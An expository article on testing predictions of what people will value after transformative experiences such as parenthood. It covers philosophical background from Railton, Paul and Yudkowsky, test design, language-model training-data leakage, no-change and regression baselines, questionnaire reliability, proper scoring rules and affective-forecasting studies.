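# Checking Simulated Post-Experience Values Against People's Actual Later Values

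## What simulated post-experience values are, and why they are hard to check

Simulated post-experience values are predictions of what a person would value after an experience they have not had, such as becoming a parent, emigrating or fighting in a war. The prediction may come from the person's own imagination, a statistical model, or a language model simulating the person. Such predictions interest philosophers and some AI researchers because several theories of what is good for people appeal to what they would want if they knew more. Some of that knowledge may come only from experience.

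A 30-year-old woman with no children who likes novelty and challenge might rank stimulation well above security on a questionnaire today. A simulator, meaning whatever produces the prediction, might predict that after some years as a mother she would rank security above stimulation. That prediction may reflect something about her in particular, or only what mothers in general value, and we can't tell which from the prediction alone.

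### Why anyone would simulate an experience

People often want things that they would not want with better information. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) builds an account of a person's good on this idea. It imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and a complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. A's good is then what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's situation. The account sets aside what A+ wants for himself because his circumstances differ from A's. A+ has no use for more information, for example, while A may need it badly.

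Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of him, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on Railton's account clear liquids are good for Lonnie whatever he craves. Philosophers call such theories full-information accounts. David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposed a general schema in which values are exactly those things that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then asked which conditions count as ideal and who "we" are, and the schema has no definite content until someone answers. Philosophers still dispute the whole approach; Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton's version can achieve all its goals.

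Idealized values are the values a person would have under conditions thought to remove error, such as full information and clear reflection. Value extrapolation means working out what those values are, or more broadly, what someone would value under conditions they are not now in. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made extrapolation central to a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in one good sense Fred wants box B. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had spent longer growing up together, to the extent that those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later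 restatement, adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control to these conditions.

Yudkowsky calls the process that does the extrapolating the "dynamic". It takes in knowledge of Fred, perhaps a full readout of his brain or an approximate model of his mind, along with facts about the world, and outputs an account of what Fred would want. Yudkowsky describes its inner workings only as "something complicated".

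Lonnie and Fred each lack a fact that a bystander could tell them in one sentence. But on one influential view, the woman of 30 could read every study of parenthood and still lack the knowledge that matters most.

### What only the experience can teach

The philosopher L. A. Paul set out that view in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her summary, *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she counts an experience as transformative if it changes the person's core values and teaches them something that no description could have taught them, because they have had no experience of that kind before. Her invented example is an offer from Dracula to become a vampire, and her real ones include having a child, joining the military and moving to another country.

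Paul bases the first half of the definition on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour and vision. When she walks out and sees red, she still learns what it is like to see it. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that a woman deciding whether to have a child is in a similar position. Looking after a niece or listening to friends cannot teach her what having a child is like, Paul argues, just as a description of Vegemite cannot teach someone its taste. So she cannot say beforehand what having a child would be worth to her. She also cannot say whether she would care less about her career, put the child's welfare above her own, or love her cat as much as before, because all of that depends on what having a child is like for her.

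Paul's argument involves two senses of "value". The main claim is about the subjective value of an outcome, meaning how good or bad it would be to live through it. Post-experience values are the things a person considers important afterwards. Paul connects the two by assuming that how an experience feels determines how it changes a person's priorities, so someone who cannot know the feeling cannot know the resulting priorities either.

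A simulator might help at that step, and Paul partly allows for this. She imagines a perfect duplicate of you who has the child first and reports back. The duplicate probably could not convey what it is like, but Paul grants that if it told you what values to assign, you could make the decision by ordinary methods. She sets the case aside as science fiction. In a footnote on Mary, she also allows that someone with a finished science of the brain might, at least arguably, work out which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause. Knowing what motherhood is like is therefore separate from predicting what a mother will hold important, and a simulator only has to do the second. Nobody has a duplicate or a finished science of the brain, which is a severe but practical obstacle.

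Some philosophers think that Paul overstates even the first difficulty. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to her, argues that people can estimate the value of such experiences in advance, and that deciding about them poses no special problem. Paul accepts that a person may assign a value that turns out close to the truth, but she calls this luck, because the person had no grounds for that value at the time. Likewise, a single correct prediction from a simulator might be luck.

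Paul holds that parenthood changes some people little at the core, and that people cannot tell beforehand whether they will be among them. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a collaborator, Xie, survey expecting parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they have learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise. Their answers can help show whether parenthood feels transformative, but not whether anyone could have predicted the parents' new priorities, because a parent can be surprised by a change that her sister expected.

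### Values, and the things people confuse with them

When trying to predict the woman's values, it is easy to predict her feelings, life satisfaction or personality instead. Her feelings are what she experiences from hour to hour or day to day, such as joy, boredom or exhaustion. Her life satisfaction is how well she thinks her life is going as a whole, which surveys often record as one number. Her personality traits are her habits of thinking, feeling and behaving, such as how sociable, orderly or anxious she tends to be. Her values are the broad goals she considers important, which she uses to choose between actions and to judge what she and others do.

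A person's day-to-day experience, life satisfaction and values can change separately. A new mother may sleep badly, rate her life lower than she did a year ago, and care more than ever about a safe home. The research on parenthood that Paul reviews mostly concerns experience and life satisfaction. Parents seem to have higher highs and lower lows than other people, and by many measures those with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average. Paul calls the evidence mixed, however, and cites one study in which fathers were more satisfied and mothers were not. These findings cannot confirm or refute the claim that the woman would put security first. Paul also suggests that having a child may change a parent's preferences, so that she rates highly a life she would have rated badly beforehand.

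Most evidence on how values change uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts ten basic values into four groups.

| Group | Values | What a person who ranks them high cares about |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Independent thought and action; novelty and challenge; pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Success by social standards; status and control |
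| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety and stability; restraint; inherited customs |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of people close by; the welfare of all people and of nature |

The values form a circle that runs from self-direction through stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, then back to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same act often serves both, while values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Surveys from 82 countries support this arrangement. Researchers measure the values with two main questionnaires. In one, people rate a list of values as guiding principles in their lives. In the other, they read short portraits of imaginary people and mark how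 much each one resembles them. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. *Psychology and Value* covers Schwartz's scheme alongside those of Vernon and Allport, Rokeach and Gouveia.

The simulated mother has moved from one side of this circle to the other. If a person's values change in the same pattern in which values differ between people, then conformity and tradition should tend to rise with security, while self-direction and hedonism fall with stimulation. A simulated mother whose security and stimulation both rose sharply would therefore look suspicious even before the birth. This is an easy way to check whether the simulated values are consistent with each other, but they can be consistent and still not match the mother's actual later values.

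A simulator can also look more accurate on these surveys than it is. Individuals differ a great deal in their priorities, but the average ranking of the ten values is similar in most societies, so a simulator that gave everyone the typical ranking would seem partly right about almost anyone.

### Three kinds of simulator

The oldest simulator is the person's own imagination. A woman considering motherhood can draw on her memories, what she has seen of other people's children and what parents have told her to imagine how her life would be. She can then fill in a questionnaire as she expects to answer it later. Paul's argument applies most strongly to this simulator, because imagination projects from past experience and she lacks the relevant experience. Railton points to another weakness, which he calls a measurement problem. Merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them, so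 a woman who spends an evening imagining herself as a mother may give different answers about her present self the next morning.

A statistical model uses records of other people. In the simplest version, researchers have questioned some women before and after a first birth, and the model adds their average change to this woman's present scores. It gives a predicted score for each value, with a margin of error. Suppose, with invented figures, that she now scores stimulation a full point above security, and that motherhood narrows that gap by 0.3 on average. The model then predicts that she will still score stimulation higher than security. It would predict the reversal for her only if it had found a group of women, similar to her in some measurable way, who changed much more than average. Railton anticipated something similar in a footnote, where he wrote that with a general theory of how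 desires vary with beliefs, one could apply the theory to the facts about A and drop the imaginary A+ altogether.

The third simulator is a language model that plays the person. It is given a description of her, such as an interview, a set of survey answers or a page of biography, and told to respond as she would after three years as a mother. Depending on the instruction, it can produce anything from questionnaire scores to a letter from her later self. The model has learned from more writing by parents than any one person could read, but its answers can be fluent without being accurate, so their accuracy has to be tested by experiment. Of the existing methods, this one is closest in form to Yudkowsky's dynamic and Paul's duplicate, though it uses a text description instead of a readout of the brain.

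### Why there is no answer key

Yudkowsky remarks that nobody has a display on the back of their neck that shows their volition. He adds that calling a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" doesn't prove that it is one, since someone could give that name to a process that models Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. We need a way to tell a good simulator from a bad one, and the two obvious ways fail.

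One way to check a simulated value is to compare it with what the person later values, but the experience has not happened yet. If the woman never has a child, there will be no later self to ask. If she does, the answer comes years after she needed it, and a single case cannot distinguish a reliable simulator from one that was right by chance.

The other is to ask her. This works for Fred. Yudkowsky grades extrapolations by their "distance" from the present person, and at a short distance the person would readily agree once someone explained, as Fred would on learning which box holds the diamond. If the woman is shown her simulated self and protests that she would never become so cautious, the simulator may be wrong, or she may be unable to judge because, like Mary in her room, she hasn't yet had the experience. If she agrees, she may have recognised herself, or she may only share the common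 idea of what mothers are like. Either way, her present judgement is in doubt. Asking the simulated mother is no better, since a badly simulated mother would also endorse her own values.

A simulator can be tested on other people who have already had the experience. For example, some women answered questionnaires at 30, had a first child, and answered again. A researcher can give the simulator only the early answers and compare its output with the later ones. Good results for many such women would be some reason to trust its output for the next woman. How strong a reason is open to dispute, and Paul suspects that more evidence will help only to a limited extent, because people still need a kind of self-knowledge that nobody has before the experience to place themselves in the right group.

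Whether the prediction matches what such people come to value is a question of fact, but whether it should have to match is a question of standard. Dracula's recruits in Paul's story all recommend the change, and she wonders whether the bite has twisted their desires. An accurate forecast of a vampire's values would tell a human very little about what is good for a human. Idealized values are also hard to check against people's reports. An actual mother knows one life from experience, while Railton's A+ would vividly grasp both motherhood and the childless life, which no living person can do. A simulation of what the woman would value with full information could therefore differ from what mothers say and still be right.

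## How a test against later values is built and scored

A test of a simulator takes two rounds of questionnaires with a prediction in between. For the woman of 30 and others like her, it runs as follows:

1. A researcher asks a group of childless women to fill in a values questionnaire.
2. The simulator receives their answers, along with anything else the test allows, such as an interview. It predicts how each woman will answer at a set later date if she has a child. The researcher stores the predictions and shows them to nobody, since a woman who reads that she will turn cautious may answer accordingly.
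3. Time passes, and some of the women have a child.
4. The women fill in the same questionnaire again.
5. The researcher compares the mothers' new answers with the predictions, and with what a few very crude predictions would have achieved.

The questionnaire has to stay the same because new wording can change the scores of someone whose values have not changed. Mothers may also come to read the old wording differently, which researchers call response shift. The women who stay childless show how much answers change over time without a child, though they may have differed from the mothers from the start.

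Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test over 13 weeks in *HorizonBench*, using everyday preferences instead of basic values and small planned events instead of motherhood. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, 160 people rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale and forecast their own later ratings. They also named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again.

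Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% came with a change of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. With a one-point threshold, the figure is 69.6%. It is unclear how much of this change the events caused, because ratings also change when nothing happens. Ratings around the planned events that fell through would give an idea of this ordinary drift, but Li and colleagues left them out of the main estimate. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

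### Why the prediction has to come first

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as one that collects predictions about the future and scores them as events unfold, because predictions made before an outcome can't draw on knowledge of it. For parenthood, this takes years. A faster alternative is a backtest, in which a researcher takes an old panel study (one that questioned the same people repeatedly), hides the later answers and asks the simulator to predict them. This works for a simple statistical model as long as the researcher fits it on some of the people and tests it on others, but a language model's training data may already include the results.

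Suppose a panel questioned women in 2008 and 2013, and a journal published the findings in 2016. A model whose training text runs to 2025 may have been trained on the finding that security rose. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) analyses this as a gap between the last date from which a forecaster may fairly use information and the date the model's training data ends. Text from that gap makes the model's backtest error smaller than it would be without the leak. *TEMPO* (2026) points out that general knowledge of how things turned out is enough to cause this, even without word-for-word recall.

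A simulator can fairly draw on what happened to other mothers. A statistical model does the same, and a language model that has read widely about parenthood may simulate it better as a result. The test goes wrong when the model has read about the women in the test, because its score is then weak evidence of how well it would do on an experience that nobody has studied. Journals mostly print averages, so this leak should help a simulator predict the average shift much more than any one woman's.

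Individual records can also end up in a model's training data. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, so a fair test of that model on that panel needs people who weren't in the training data. Other models may have been trained on such records by accident, which may be hard to detect. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that existing memorization tests miss contamination in smaller and open-source models.

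Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because language models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge comes from after a given date. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar instruction by having models play people with little knowledge of a subject. The models rated obscure real products and organisations, each paired with an invented one whose name looked similar (psyllium husk was paired with "Psyllyer humb"). The prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item.

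Lee and colleagues asked simulated people whether they knew the real items, putting 96 questions to each of two models, and the simulated people never said they did. Yet across five models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on a seven-point scale. The twins were not perfect matches, and without human ratings for comparison, the size of the error in the simulated ratings is unknown. Still, the result is a warning that a model told it is a woman in 2008 may draw on knowledge she would not have had.

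It also weakens the easiest check, which is to ask the model. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes a prompt for this, with questions about whether the model knows a given paper, which direction the effect took and what the test statistic was. A correct answer is good evidence of a leak, but a "no" is weaker evidence that there was none.

Some evidence counts against memory as the explanation for accurate predictions. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) split its papers by year and found that a model with training data up to October 2023 did better on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year. If the model had been relying on memory, it should have done worse on the 2024 papers. Those papers may have been easier to predict, though, and a model is more likely to remember a famous panel finding, repeated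 in hundreds of later articles, than the result of a single field experiment.

Even when a model has no memory of the results, the researcher's questions can give away part of the answer. For example, a researcher who knows that an old panel found a change in security may ask only about security. Recording predictions for all ten values avoids this. The researcher should also store the exact model and the date of the run. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that a baseline rate of giving in simulated societies moved from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days while the model's name stayed the same.

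### The average, the spread and the individual

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a first child raises the security score of half the women by 0.6 points and lowers that of the other half by 0.2. A simulator could correctly predict the average shift (a rise of 0.2), the spread of shifts (some scores rise a good deal while others fall a little), or which shift a particular woman will have.

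A simulator that predicts a rise of 0.2 for everyone gets the average exactly right but misses the spread entirely. Another might predict a rise of 0.6 for a randomly chosen half of the women and a fall of 0.2 for the rest. It gets both the average and the spread right, but its predictions contain no information about any particular woman. Its mean squared error is also twice that of the first simulator, 0.32 against 0.16, because it is badly wrong about half of the women.

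Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly reassigning a model's answers among respondents leaves the group result unchanged but removes all information about individuals. They studied digital twins, which are language models that receive a real person's past answers and respond as that person. Across 12 reconstructed behavioural studies and one on party politics, the twins could reproduce average human effects but gave little information about who differed from the average.

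A simulation can get the spread across people wrong even when its other results are accurate. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, found that the standard deviation of simulations built from demographic facts alone was only 0.70 times that of the real people. Using interviews and surveys together raised this to 0.87. A test should therefore report the three results separately, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) does across 19 preregistered studies, with separate measures for individual accuracy, correlation across people and the ratio of variances. This lets readers check the result that matters for their purpose, since someone planning services for mothers may need only the average, while the woman of 30 needs the individual prediction.

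### What a simulator has to beat

Most people's values next year will look much like their values this year, so a simulator can score well by predicting nothing at all. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) found this in long records of people's behaviour, where most of what months-old data could still predict was stable information about the person. The fair comparison is therefore with the no-change baseline, which predicts that each woman's second answers will equal her first:

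skill = 1 − MSE(simulator) / MSE(no change)

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared gap between predicted and actual scores across everyone in the test. A skill of 1 means the simulator predicted every score exactly, 0 means it did only as well as assuming that nobody changes, and a negative skill means it did worse than that assumption.

The highest possible skill depends on how reliable the questionnaire is. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* describes classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. Researchers usually estimate reliability by giving the same people the questionnaire twice within a short time and correlating their answers.

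In a constructed example, security scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 (variance 0.64) at both waves. Their test-retest reliability, r, is 0.8, the correlation between the two waves, s, is 0.7, and the true average rise is 0.2.

| Prediction of the later score | How the error arises | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 × 0.64 × (1 − 0.7) + 0.2² | 0.424 | 0 |
| Earlier score plus the right average shift | 2 × 0.64 × (1 − 0.7) | 0.384 | 0.09 |
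| Regression on the earlier score | 0.64 × (1 − 0.7²) | 0.326 | 0.23 |
| Regression on the true earlier value | 0.64 − 0.448² / 0.512 | 0.248 | 0.42 |
| Perfect knowledge of the true later value | 0.64 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.128 | 0.70 |

The regression does better than the shifted score because it allows for extreme answers drifting back towards the average. Suppose the average security score is 4.0 at the first wave and our woman scores 5.0. Assuming no change gives a prediction of 5.0, and adding the average rise of 0.2 gives 5.2. The regression starts from the new average of 4.2 and adds only 0.7 of her one-point lead, which gives 4.9. It predicts that her score will fall although the average woman's rises, partly because some of her high score was probably chance. Intelligence testers make the same kind of correction. In an example from *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence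 scores*, a score of 120 on a test with a mean of 100 and a correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 116.

A simulator should score below 0.326, because anyone with data on earlier mothers can reach that score with a spreadsheet. A simulator that scores 0.35 may look good compared with assuming no change, but it is still worse than the spreadsheet. No simulator, however good, can score below 0.128, because that much of the second answer is noise.

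Simulators that work from long interviews may reduce their error without predicting how having a child will change a woman. A two-hour interview may reveal her present values better than the questionnaire did, and that alone could lower the error from 0.326 towards the 0.248 in the table. To check for this, the researcher can ask the same simulator for the woman's later answers supposing she has no child. If those match the mothers' real answers equally well, simulating the experience has not improved the prediction.

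Correlating predicted change with observed change looks like a more direct test, but observed change is a poor measure. Its reliability is

(r − s) / (1 − s)

which here is 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33. (*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the general formula, which allows the two waves to have different reliabilities.) Two thirds of the variation in how much the women seem to have changed is noise, so a list of the women who changed most would to a large extent be a list of women who had an odd day with the questionnaire.

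A change score can have low reliability even when people really changed. *Beyond classical metrics* notes that if everyone changes by the same amount, even a perfect instrument gives a change score with a reliability near zero or undefined. The average shift would be real, but there would be no individual differences to predict. Averages can also be estimated much more precisely than individual changes. With 400 mothers, the standard error on the average rise of 0.2 is only about 0.03.

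Accuracy percentages barely show how well a simulator predicts individual differences. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* follows earlier research in scoring individual accuracy as one minus the average absolute error divided by the range of the scale. In the constructed example, with bell-shaped scores on a scale from 1 to 6, predicting the correct later average for every woman scores 87%. Predicting each woman's true later value scores 94%, so information about the individual can add at most seven percentage points.

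### How steady real questionnaires are

The assumed reliability of 0.8 is probably too high. A Japanese study, *Personal values in adolescence and their associations with metabolic biomarkers in adulthood*, used items based on Schwartz's theory to ask adults what they had valued at 15 or 16. The retest figures after one month ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, except for one item at 0.37.

Panel studies also suggest that low correlations between waves come more from noise than from real change. In a 12-year panel, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* found average correlations of 0.53 and 0.55 between waves one year apart and 0.53 between waves three years apart. If real change were the main cause, the correlations should have been noticeably lower after three years than after one. Scores for broader groups of values can be more stable. In German data, *Are values stable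 throughout adulthood?* found correlations between 0.43 and 0.72 for three of the four groups: openness to change, conservation and self-enhancement. The fourth, self-transcendence, was the least stable at first but became steadier over time.

If r is 0.65, near the middle of the Japanese range, s is 0.53 and the other figures stay the same, the no-change error is 0.642, the regression error is 0.460 and the floor is 0.224. The reliability of the change score drops to 0.26. These results are a rough guide, because the two correlations come from different questionnaires and the Japanese one concerns remembered values, but they are probably closer to what a real test would face than the constructed example.

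The test needs a questionnaire with retest reliability, meaning that a person gives similar answers when asked again, for example a month later. People sometimes quote internal reliability, which is easy to mistake for this but measures whether the items for one value agree with each other on one occasion. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports that the revised portrait questionnaire reliably measures 15 of its 19 values in the vast majority of groups, but this refers to internal reliability. Short forms tend to have lower internal reliability. *The Relation Between Human Values and Perceived Situation Characteristics in Everyday Life* reports a range of 0.43 to 0.77 for a 21-item version and 0.57 to 0.87 for a 57-item version.

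The researcher could raise a reliability of 0.65 to about 0.79 by having the women answer the questionnaire in two sittings at each wave and averaging the results, provided that they don't simply remember their answers from the first sitting. This would also lower the floor. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) separates irreducible error, which depends only on how one defines the task, from learning error, which also depends on the method. A better questionnaire can reduce the irreducible error, which a better simulator can't do. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, add that any claim about what is unpredictable holds only relative to the information available, and this applies to the 0.326 as well as to any floor.

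Using one reliability for everybody is a simplification. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australian adults over two years and found that people's more important values tended to be more stable. A prediction of no change is therefore more likely to be right for a person's top value than for one they hardly care about, and the baselines should allow for that.

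### Scoring a range of outcomes against one life

The 30-year-old woman's values after having a child may depend on chance, such as whether the baby sleeps or screams and whether her employer is kind or goes bankrupt. Her later values are only one of many outcomes she might have had, and a single predicted number doesn't show that range. A simulator can instead give a distribution, for instance by running a hundred times and reporting every answer. The researcher then has to score those hundred answers against the one she actually gives.

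Proper scoring rules do this. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is in, and it is proper if a forecaster can expect the lowest penalty by reporting the true probabilities. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) explains the purpose as encouraging honesty and preventing hedging. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, has a form that suits repeated runs, which *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives:

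CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the woman's actual answer, X and X′ are two independent runs of the simulator, and E means the average over many runs. The first term is the typical distance between the simulator's answers and the actual one. The second gives credit for the simulator's own spread, so that a range reflecting real uncertainty doesn't score worse than an overconfident forecast. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) notes that the CRPS equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, and that it is always in the units of the questionnaire.

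Suppose that of women exactly like ours, half end up with a security score of 4 and half with 5. These are the average penalties over many such women:

| Forecast | Squared error of its average | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 for certain | 0.25 | 0.50 | Infinite |
| 4 or 5, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 5 with 90% probability, otherwise 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.20 |

Squared error does not distinguish the true forecast from one that predicts an outcome that never occurs, but both proper scores do. They can still favor the worse forecaster when only one woman is scored. If she ends up at 5, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 90% chance gets a log score of 0.11, while one who gave it the true 50% chance gets 0.69, and lower is better. The scores rank the two forecasters correctly only when averaged over many women, and an average over a few dozen is still very uncertain.

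The two proper scores can also disagree. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues that the CRPS favours outcomes near the middle of the forecast, even if the forecast gave them almost no probability. If a simulator predicts that a woman will become either much more or much less cautious, and she stays as she was, the CRPS scores the forecast leniently. The paper recommends always including the log score. However, if none of the hundred runs gave her actual answer, the log score's penalty is infinite. It seems sensible to report both scores, and to spread a little probability over every possible answer before computing the log score.

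The baselines need distributions too. In the constructed example with r at 0.8, if the scores are bell-shaped, the regression's calibrated forecast has a standard deviation of 0.57 around its central guess and an average CRPS of 0.32. Even a simulator that predicted the true later value perfectly should report a range, because the woman's answer will scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.36. Its average CRPS would be 0.20.

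### How long to wait

Strong reactions fade, so a questionnaire three weeks after the birth may measure exhaustion more than values. After ten years, the answers reflect much besides the child, and some of the women will have dropped out. Up to a point, a longer wait makes the change score more reliable, because real change has more time to build up while the noise stays the same. In the 12-year panel, the average correlation over the full period was 0.44. With a retest reliability of 0.65, that would raise the reliability of the change score from 0.26 to 0.37.

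Whether a change appears to have lasted also depends on the comparison group. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) followed people for two months after a conversation with an AI system. Their advantage over people who had a neutral conversation shrank by 15.8 points on a 100-point scale. The paper attributes about 62% of that shrinkage to movement in the neutral group, assuming that the people who dropped out did not differ in unmeasured ways from those who stayed. Similarly, a gap between mothers and childless women in how much they value security could close because the childless women came to value it more.

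Measuring later values in several waves, say at six months, two years and five years, is better than measuring them once. The researcher should choose which wave decides the test before it starts, or they may be tempted to pick the one where the simulator looks best.

### Checking answers against behaviour

So far the test compares one set of questionnaire answers with another. Wu, Chen and Huang (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale*, point out that people can rate honesty and helping others as highly important yet often neglect both in daily life. A mother may rate security as important because mothers are expected to value it.

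Values questionnaires can predict some behaviour. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018), a study of 271 students, the revised portrait questionnaire predicted prosocial and pro-environmental behaviour better than the other value measures in the analysis. But stated values and behaviour don't always change together. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* measured both over four waves. The average score for self-enhancement values fell from −0.38 to −0.79, while achievement behaviour barely changed, from −0.13 to −0.04. Simulators may show a similar gap between what people say and what they do. Park and colleagues found that richer interviews and surveys improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of choices in games played for real money.

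That is a reason to predict behaviour too, and to record the prediction at the same time as the others. The simulator might predict whether the woman will move to a quieter street, buy life insurance or turn down a job abroad. But behaviour is an imperfect measure of values too. A mother who cuts her working hours may care less about her career than she did, or she may not have found a nursery place. Her questionnaire answers help to distinguish the two. If she still rates achievement as highly as before, the lack of a nursery place is the more likely explanation.

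## How well people predict their later feelings

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run a version of this test on people's predictions of their own feelings, which are called affective forecasts. They ask people how they will feel after some event, then ask how they feel once it has happened. The tests measure feelings rather than values, but they show where people are fairly good at imagining a life they are not yet living and where they are not.

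The best-known finding is the impact bias, people's tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings. Both sides of the main dispute accept that people make this error but disagree about how large it is and how much of it comes from the wording of the questions.

### Tenure, break-ups and a housing lottery

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reported six studies with more than a thousand participants. In each study, people predicted how they would feel some time after an event, and the researchers compared these predictions with how people who had experienced it actually felt. The events were the end of a romance, a failure to get tenure, an election defeat, unflattering personality feedback, an account of a child's death and rejection by an employer.

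For the tenure study, the team used records from the University of Texas at Austin. Assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the years after being granted or refused a permanent post, and people who had already received a decision reported how happy they were. Wilson and Gilbert's 2005 review, *Affective Forecasting*, reports that the professors overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after a refusal. *Accuracy and Artifact*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Levine, Lench and colleagues, puts the gap between forecast and reported feelings in this study at 0.69 standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The gap ranges from 0.46 to 1.06 in four of the other studies, but is −0.10 in the romance study, which means no overestimate. That figure may hide an error, because it combines predictions about finding a partner and losing one, and Gilbert and colleagues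 had expected an error only about losing one.

In the tenure and romance studies, one group of people forecast their feelings and a different group reported theirs. This comparison can test the average forecast but not any one person's, and it can mislead if the two groups differ. For example, academics who are denied tenure may have cared less about the job from the start.

A study of student housing by Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) avoids that problem, because a lottery decided who lived where. Wilson and Gilbert report that students predicted, on a seven-point scale, how happy they would be overall a year after moving into a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the dormitory to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. Levine and colleagues give gaps of 1.01 and 1.00 standard deviations for the paper's two studies, among the larger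 gaps in their meta-analysis.

Because a lottery assigned the housing, the students in good and bad dormitories were on average equally cheerful and easy-going beforehand. Their equal happiness afterwards therefore means that the dormitory had little effect on overall happiness. Researchers can't assign parenthood by lottery, so a test on mothers will always have to account for differences that existed before they had children. Living in a dormitory is also a much milder experience than having a child, and presumably less new to the students than a first child is to a parent.

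### Why imagination overshoots

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons for the error, and several of them would apply to a woman imagining motherhood. She may picture the wrong event, since "having a child" covers everything from an easy baby to years of illness. She may have picked up false theories about how parents feel. She may start from the first days after the birth, when feelings are strongest, and adjust too little for the passage of time. People may also exaggerate a forecast to motivate themselves, for example by imagining failure as more terrible than it would be so that they work.

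The remaining two reasons have received the most attention. The first, focalism, is the tendency to think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. Football fans who imagine a win picture the game and leave out the deadlines at work, the car repairs and the visiting friends. Levine and colleagues report that fans in one study mispredicted their feelings because they overestimated how much they would think about the result. Fans who first went through the other things likely to occupy them afterwards made more moderate forecasts, though these were still too extreme.

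Immune neglect is people's failure to foresee how they will cope with bad events. People explain away bad news, find fault with what they have lost and see advantages in what they have left. Gilbert and colleagues call these defences a psychological immune system and argue that they work best when people don't notice them, which would explain why people leave them out of their forecasts. If that is right, immune neglect should make people overestimate bad feelings but not good ones, whereas the other causes can lead them to overestimate both.

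Two of the experiments tested this by making the bad news easy or hard to explain away. In one, people who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single capricious interviewer had turned them down than if a whole team had. In the other, criticism of a person's character hurt less when it came from a computer than from a clinician. Participants in both experiments failed to predict the difference. These experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than the tenure study, whose result could come from any of the six causes.

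Coping may matter even more for decisions that people can't take back. Wilson and Gilbert report that people are often happier with irrevocable choices, such as a sweater from a shop that allows no returns, because they do more to come to terms with them. Having a child is among the hardest choices to reverse, so on this account a woman could easily underestimate how content she would be with a life that looks unattractive to her now.

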